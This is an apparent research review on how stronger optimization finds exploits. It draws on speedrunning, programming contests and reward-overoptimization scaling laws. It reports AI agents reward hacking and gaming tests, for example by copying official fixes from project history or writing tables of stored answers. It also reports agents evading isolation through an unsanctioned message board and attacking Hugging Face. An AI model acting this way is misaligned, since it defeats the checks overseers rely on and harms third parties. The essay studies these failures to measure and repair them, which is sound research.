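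If searchers work separately, numbers and time are interchangeable. Suppose each searcher has a probability *p* of finding a certain flaw in a year. Then *n* searchers will find it within *t* years with probability

1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

Ten people searching for ten years do as well as a hundred searching for one. Greater ability raises *p*, the chance that one person finds the flaw in a year of searching. If nobody in the group understands the system well enough to find it, *p* is zero, and extra people or years don't help.

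We can't use the speedrunning record to separate these causes. Games gain players as they age, and the number of past records, which predicts progress better than the date does, reflects both age and player numbers. Ability has also changed somewhat. With emulators, memory viewers and other people's notes, a runner today can find glitches that an equally clever runner in 1998 could not. In that sense the community's members have become stronger optimizers, but their tools improved while their numbers grew, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

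Sharing also makes it more likely that players can combine the knowledge an exploit requires. Suppose an exploit requires two pieces of knowledge, and each of 100 players independently has a 5% chance of knowing each piece. The chance that at least one player knows both is about 22% if they work alone, but sharing everything raises the chance that the group has both to about 99%. The code-execution exploit in *Super Mario Bros.*, for example, depended on one player happening to have unusual knowledge of the graphics chip.

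### What programming contests show

Speedrunning communities don't keep a complete record of failed attempts, but the software company MathWorks kept one for the 19 programming contests that Miu and colleagues analysed. The contests each lasted a week and had 120 participants on average, with 47,967 entries in total. The problems were too hard to solve exactly in the time available, so there was always room for improvement.

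In the programming contests that Miu and colleagues studied, the best entry scored on average 40 times better than the first, although only about 6% of entries took the lead. Contestants usually drew directly on five or fewer earlier entries. But tracing each line of code to its origin showed that successful entries contained the work of 19 people on average. A contestant could therefore benefit from most of the group's progress just by copying the current leader.

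Successful small changes to the leading entry ("tweaks") outnumbered successful big departures from it ("leaps") by 16 to one, but each tweak gained much less. On a scale that makes the contests comparable, a successful tweak gained 0.0003 on average and a successful leap gained 0.0033. Multiplying these gains by the number of successes suggests that tweaks produced about 60% of the total progress and leaps about 40%.

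Leaps look even better if we count the attempts. Contestants submitted only two or three times as many tweaks as leaps, so a tweak was five to eight times as likely to take the lead. But a successful leap gained 11 times as much as a successful tweak, so the average leap, including failures, added roughly 1.4 to 2 times as much as the average tweak. This estimate is rough because gains varied enormously and leaps probably took longer to write. It still suggests that contestants may have tried too few leaps, perhaps because most leaps fail and each person had only a week.

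If speedrunners are similarly cautious, their record may understate what a searcher could find if failure had few consequences for it. An AI developer, for example, can let a thousand copies of a model fail. However, a leap in these contests is an entry whose code differs greatly from the leader's, which isn't the same as an exploit that breaks a deeper layer.

The contests also can't show how much sharing helped, because the analysis covers only periods when everyone could see everyone else's code. Individual differences seem to have mattered as well. Miu, Gulley and colleagues found that most of the progress came from people who switched flexibly between copying and trying something new (*Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*, 2020).

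### Copies that share their notes

AI systems can pool discoveries too. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes several systems that already ran many copies of a model on one problem, and predicts that developers will train agents to cooperate. Copies can leave notes for one another during a task. They can also share discoveries through training. If a trick earns a reward in one training run and changes the model, every later copy inherits the change, which passes the skill on more completely than any speedrunner can.

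But a hundred copies of a model are less varied than a hundred people. In the example with two pieces of knowledge, the copies either all know a piece from training or all lack it. If the model has a 5% chance of knowing each piece, the whole group has a 0.25% chance of knowing both, and sharing what they know from training doesn't help. However, a model that has read much of the internet may know far more than any one player. If it has a 90% chance of knowing each piece, a single copy has an 81% chance of knowing both. Copies can still gain by sharing what they learn during the search.

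Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and identical instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. A separate agent judged whether each reported flaw was real and new. Agents built on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while agents built on a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 41. If the two runs used similar amounts of computation, greater ability made the search more than six times as productive with the same number of searchers. (When AI agents speedran games, by contrast, extra tries per turn mattered more than the choice of model.)

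The benefit of the forum is less clear. Anthropic also ran copies of Mythos Preview separately, assigning each a section of the projects' core code. These copies found 21 flaws while processing 6.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The group with the forum found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, but about half of those flaws lay outside the core code. Within the core code, the two methods found flaws at similar rates per token. The group's main advantage may have been its freedom to choose where to look, although its members also built tools and specialised.

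Anthropic found that copies of the same model tend to make the same choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate branches of a project the same name. Groups also pooled facts badly. In another test, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all shared pointed to the wrong one, but each agent also had some useful facts that the others lacked. An agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups of most models did so only 17–36% of the time, but groups of Claude Mythos 5 reached about 85%. More capable agents may gain more from working together.

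How much extra searchers help also depends on the task. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Teams with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which splits easily into separate parts. On a planning task where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Extra agents might therefore help more with finding flaws in different parts of a program, which is more like the financial task, than with combining those flaws into one long exploit, which is more like the planning task.

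### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger group of agents formed by accident in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a security test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of those agents then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

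Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way, and they were trying to fool the scoring system. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked. METR concludes that the group reached several intermediate goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

Some of this resembles a speedrunning community. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then coordinated hundreds of others. Agents also risked their own results on experiments that would inform the others. When one of them posted a breakthrough against Hugging Face, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%, rather like contestants abandoning their own ideas to copy the leader. So many copies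 of a single model can form something like a community within days, even when the developer is trying to keep them apart.

It is harder to say how much working together improved the search, because nobody ran the same number of agents without the board for comparison. METR couldn't determine how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. In the period METR studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scoring, though many of their runs ended abruptly on 12 July.

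Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out answers that would have passed the test. But they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring would also check how they had obtained those answers, so they spent days looking for ways around that check. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same internal model. Similar agents may be especially likely to accept each other's mistakes, and here the board spread this mistake to newcomers.

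METR used AI agents to analyse most of the messages, and warns that the agents may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. The incident also combined many searchers with an unusually persistent model, so we can't tell from it which mattered more.

### Beyond what people have found

People found most of the known glitches in games by hand, so a better-equipped searcher could find more. Better tools can also help a less skilled searcher catch up with an expert. In *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things*, Thacker (2026) describes wanting a game-breaking bug for the annual tournament of *NetHack*, an old dungeon-exploring game. A friend who has won the game and its variants around 300 times shows off new bugs there nearly every year. Thacker is less skilled at finding them, so he gave the job to an AI model, GPT-5.6 Daybreak Blue. Within a few hours,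 it found a crash that a player could trigger at any time. The bug may have been recent, so this doesn't show that generations of players had missed it.

Anthropic's experiment allows a rough estimate of how many flaws one search can miss. The group with the forum found 12 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found. It also found about 133 flaws in the core code. If that was the same fraction of the total, the core code had about 230 flaws, and about 90 would remain after both searches. The true number is probably higher, since both searches were likely to find the easiest flaws first.

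Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for an old game. Researchers could give AI agents the four Mario games without the wiki, then count how many of the 237 glitches they rediscover and how many new ones they find. They would need a model whose training data didn't describe the glitches, which may be hard to find because people have written so much about them.

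## Do AI systems drift further from the goal as optimization gets stronger?

Evidence on whether stronger optimization damages a goal has to come from AI experiments that measure both the proxy and the goal, because speedrunning leaderboards can't show this. Researchers can strengthen optimization by sampling more answers, training for longer or using a more capable model, but these methods don't all have the same effect.

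### A score that rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how performance on the goal changes throughout optimization. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model (a language model that scores answers) with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model would prefer. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which represents the goal.

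They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In both cases, they measured optimization strength by a distance *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The curves that fitted the gold score *R* were

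R(d) = d (α − β d) for best-of-n

R(d) = d (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α sets how quickly early optimization improves the answers, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downward. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The gold score is measured in standard deviations from the original model's average.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2:

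| Answers sampled | KL divergence | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Past 148 answers, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, which is proxy divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls more slowly than the best-of-n curve. At twice its peak distance, it still has 61% of its best score, whereas the best-of-n curve has lost all its gains by twice its own peak distance. But reinforcement learning needs a much larger *d* for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues warn against using *d* to compare the two methods.

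The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data led to better gold scores. A larger language model made surprisingly little difference. The only two sizes tested, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, peaked at almost the same distance from where they started, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

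The smooth curves are averages over many questions, and the curve for a single question can look quite different. One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small proxy scored "a sponge" highest, which is correct. Out of 100, it scored a tornado highest, with a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a lower gold score. Out of 30,000, it scored a pothole highest, and the gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge. So the gold model was only a proxy too, and the experiment does not measure any harm from the difference between its scores and what people want.

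### Sudden falls

With a curve of this kind, an observer who measures the gold score can get some warning before it peaks. In the invented example, the gold score after ten answers, well before the peak, is 0.83, but it would be 1.18 if the curve did not bend.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases with much less warning. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic rules, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained agents on the faulty rewards, then scored them on the true reward, as the paper defined it. They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. With five of the nine faulty rewards, larger networks earned a lower true reward, and in four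 of those five, the true reward fell suddenly at a certain network size.

In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The true goal included short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because many more cars were on the motorway than waiting to join it, but it made the average journey much longer. Nobody could have extrapolated this strategy from the small networks' results, because they contained no partial version of it.

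Some of the other falls in true reward are less clearly harmful. In the pandemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Their true reward fell because it also counted the political cost of acting before the public could see a problem. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but spent more on insulin, which lowered the true reward because it was based on the cost of treatment. Many people would prefer the larger network in both cases.

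The remaining four faulty rewards did no such damage, so larger networks do not always turn a faulty reward into a problem. In *Riverraid*, one rewarded the agent for surviving without shooting, and larger networks generally flew better and scored more points in the ordinary game. A few agents did find a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game kept running.

It would have been hard to identify the dangerous proxies beforehand by checking how well they tracked the true reward. In most of the tasks where Pan and colleagues observed reward hacking, the proxy and true rewards were clearly positively correlated, even for the trained agents. They also tried to detect misbehaving agents by comparing them with a smaller, trusted one, but every detector they tested performed close to chance on at least one task.

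### What later experiments changed

The rise and fall has also appeared in other settings, though its exact shape is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted the results for these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score. But a quadratic curve in *d*, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well.

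Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of feedback can support. They prove that, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, the average gain in true reward can't exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, *K* is the limit on KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *p* is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms inside the brackets sets the ceiling. Once *K* is the larger one, more optimization can't raise the ceiling, but more feedback can.

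Adding comparisons raises the best achievable gold score very slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion. Aouad and colleagues tested this prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted the best gold scores closely. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well in most settings, so slow growth is better established than the square root. They tested best-of-n and an idealized version of reinforcement learning, but did not train a language model against the proxies.

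Gao's team compared proxies that differed only in size, so a developer can't assume from their finding about larger proxies that any big reward model is robust. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight publicly available reward models, with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit a reward model's weaknesses. The models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, and one with 20 billion parameters did worse than several much smaller ones on most kinds of exploit.

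Some newer evidence also suggests that the language model's own size has only a weak effect. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of three sizes to score well with a weak AI grader, which marked their medical answers against a list of criteria. At the start, a panel of stronger AI models rejected about 39% of the newly awarded credit. That share rose by about 25 percentage points during training, at every size. Yet the quality of the answers hardly fell, as the panel's own score for them finished within 2% of its peak.

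The location of a proxy's errors can matter as much as the strength of the search. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this in a tiny example where every quantity is exact. When the proxy's worst mistakes are on outputs that are already rare before optimization, picking the best of more and more samples first raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10. A more restricted optimizer, with a single setting to adjust, ends at 0.60. But when the proxy's worst mistake is on a common output, the restricted optimizer also does very badly, with a true reward of about 0.04. Weak optimization protects people from errors that are hard to find but does little about errors on common outputs.

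### Do more capable models cheat more?

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 measures how often a model exploits a test, not how far it drifts from the goal. The counts also conflict, likely in part because a more capable model is better at finding exploits but can also solve more tasks without them. Training can separately change how likely a model is to use an exploit it finds.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written instructions and told models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the best performer on the ordinary tasks, cheated on 54% of the tasks in one set based on large software projects and 76% in another, but 2.9% in a set of simpler puzzles. However, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker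 Claude Sonnet 3.7.

More attempts also led to slightly more cheating and slightly more legitimate solutions. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions with feedback, the average cheating rate on one set of tasks rose from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on the ordinary version of the tasks rose from 80% to 83%.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found that stronger models drifted less from the goal. Agents had to build 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. They could see tests of each feature by itself, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. All the models did well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden ones, so the gap between the two scores was smaller for stronger models.

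That gap includes many failures that weren't attempts to cheat. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because the agent had written each command separately and the pieces couldn't share information. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate, and found that deliberate exploits were rare. The result probably reflects stronger models being better programmers more than their being less willing to cheat.

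Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. In the most striking case, an agent wrote a genuine compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. It passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, the agent wrote a table that recognised the visible test programs and printed their stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever version had the higher visible score, so it discarded the genuine compiler and kept the table.

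Experiments within a single model family give a cleaner comparison, because less changes between the weak version and the strong one. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 in the same exploitable environment. The 1.5-billion-parameter model hacked 8% of the time, the 7-billion model 48%, and the 14-billion model 65%. However, hacking did not always rise with a model's understanding of its evaluator. A version of Llama 3 with extra instruction training scored well above similar-sized base models on a measure of that understanding but hacked about as often as they did.

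Training on an exploitable reward can also create a habit of exploiting tests. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models learned in an environment where they could override the code that checked their answers. On a standard programming test given afterward, Qwen3-8B hacked at a rate of 3% after a first stage of training on examples and 17% after reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a similar difference on another benchmark, where DeepSeek-V3 exploited 0.6% of tasks and R1-Zero, a related model trained with reinforcement learning, exploited 13.9%. But it does not infer a general effect of scale, partly because hack rates depend heavily on what a model can see in each test.

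*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the source of that pair, also includes strong models that hardly hack. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks with no exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted exploits in 21 text games, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 best combined few hacks with many honest wins. The same paper found that a model's behaviour with one kind of exploit didn't predict its behaviour with another. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend in hacking over time, but among Anthropic's reasoning models, hacking trended downward as capability increased.

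The largest swings appear in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used AI judges to search 3,810 passing attempts across five benchmarks for clear evidence of deliberate exploits. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix problems in real software projects, many agents found the official fix in the project's stored history and copied it. The table shows the share of passed tasks on which each model did something like this.

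| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

A model that stops cheating may fail the task instead, and failed tasks don't count here. This explains little of Anthropic's fall, since Fable 5 had cheated on 24 (67%) of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. Differences in access could explain more. The models didn't all have the same access to the internet or to the projects' histories, so Luo and colleagues decline to credit the drop to better alignment, and the same caution applies to the rise.

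### Repairing the reward

If a proxy fails under pressure, developers can try to mend it as they go. Gao's team worked out what their formula implies for a developer who retrains the reward model on fresh judgements during training. With *k* equal stages, each with its own reward model, the gold score becomes

R(d) = d (α − β log d + β log k)

The peak then moves *k* times further out and is *k* times as high, so retraining once, halfway through, would double the best achievable score. This assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. The paper doesn't test this and notes that it must fail for large enough *k*.

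*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It tests a system that patches the training environment whenever a detector catches a coding agent exploiting it. Across 20 training runs, the repairs cut reward hacking from 36.9% to 0.06%. They also raised the share of new tasks the agents could solve within eight attempts from 21.7% to 46.7%. Patching worked better than penalizing the agents for hacks or leaving the hacked attempts out of training. Fixing everything before training was not enough, because some exploits appeared only after the agent had improved for a while. Similarly, a better searcher finds flaws in maintained software that earlier searches missed.

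Luo's team followed three repairs closely. In one, they blocked the command that an agent had used to read a hidden test, replayed the agent's actions and confirmed that the command no longer worked. This nearly misled them, because another copy of the test was still on the machine. When they let agents try again, one of seven attempts read it. They removed the copy, and no later attempt reached the information. In another case, three models had downloaded the same answer from different websites, so the only effective repair was to cut off the internet. After that, one model solved the task honestly in one of its three attempts, and all the other attempts failed.

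Rerunning an exploit is a much better way to check whether it has been blocked than asking an AI judge. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) used a judge to decide whether new tests blocked known exploits. The judge classified seven exploitable tasks as repaired, but only one of them was.

Adding more tests has mixed results. When Zhao's team let agents see tests that combined several features, the gap for a database task shrank from 35 percentage points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero but also worsened performance on the ordinary tasks. Giving models a way to stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

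Developers now combine several of these defences. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers graded each submission on a separate machine image, removed the parts of a project's history that could reveal the solution, and gave no reward for passes that an AI judge identified as hacks. The AI judge is itself a proxy, however, and the agent may learn to satisfy it.

### AI agents that speedrun

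The closest AI counterpart to speedrunning is the benchmark by Fujinuma and colleagues discussed earlier. In one part, agents play *Pokémon Blue* live from the screen. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames (about 44 minutes) to win the first gym badge, GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474, and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. The human record is about 40,435 frames, or 11 minutes. Opus 5 lost time because its whole team was knocked out twice.

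In the other part, agents work more like the maker of a TAS. They edit a full list of inputs, replay it and see how long it took. Agents given a slow working run of a level mostly polished it, and those that built their own route finished much faster. But some agents couldn't finish the level without the slow run.

Some agents started from much better runs. GPT-5.6 Sol worked for 200 turns on a 2003 tool-assisted run of *Super Mario Bros.* and saved three frames out of 18,834. Merging two near-optimal runs worked better, producing a run 26 frames shorter than the faster of the two. This resembles how runners combine one another's tricks.

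The number of tries mattered more than the choice of model. For example, GLM 5.2, a publicly available model, came close to the human record on the first level of *Super Mario Land* when it was allowed up to 200 replays per turn. Familiarity with the game may also matter. The best improvement on a starting run was 24.4% in *Pokémon* but 5.9% in *Tuxemon*, a little-known free game of the same type.

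Fujinuma and colleagues don't report any agent using a glitch or mention checking for one. The improvements they explain are ordinary, such as avoiding a lost battle or cutting out failed lives. The human *Pokémon* record also comes from a glitchless category, so Opus 5 was four times slower than a person playing largely as the designers intended. These results don't support the idea that more optimization leads agents to deeper exploits, but they aren't strong evidence against it either, since 200 turns is very little compared with decades of human searching. The benchmark also can't show a proxy diverging from a goal, because a low frame count was the whole goal.

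### How far can the curves be extended?

Gao's best-of-n formula extrapolated successfully from 1,000 answers to 60,000, but that only raised the KL divergence from about 6 to 10. The formula must eventually fail, because it predicts that the gold score will fall without limit. Best-of-n can only choose among answers that the original model might write, and if those answers have limited length, the gold score can't fall below that of the worst one. Where the real curve flattens out depends on how large the proxy's errors can get and which outcomes they occur with, and results from weaker optimization may not show either.

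Extending a curve to more capable models is riskier than extending it to more samples. More samples from the same model mostly uncover rarer versions of what it already does, but a more capable model may do something new, as the larger networks in the traffic task did when they parked their cars on the slip road. The warning from Gao's team about models that can manipulate the proxy also matters more now, because their experiments used far weaker models than those of 2026.

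Hack rates are even harder to extrapolate. Extending OpenAI's rise from 2% to 68% would have given a badly wrong prediction for the next model, which scored zero. Assuming that later models will also score zero would be just as unwise. Even if the 96 tasks used to test that model were a random sample, finding no cheating would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The count also includes only exploits that the judges could recognise, and a stronger model might use one that they couldn't.

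A better test would give several generations of models the same tasks, with the same access to the internet and to each project's history, and would measure the quality of the finished work separately from the score. Luo and colleagues already have the tasks and judges, but they would need to rerun the older models under the same conditions as the new ones, and keep doing so as new models come out.
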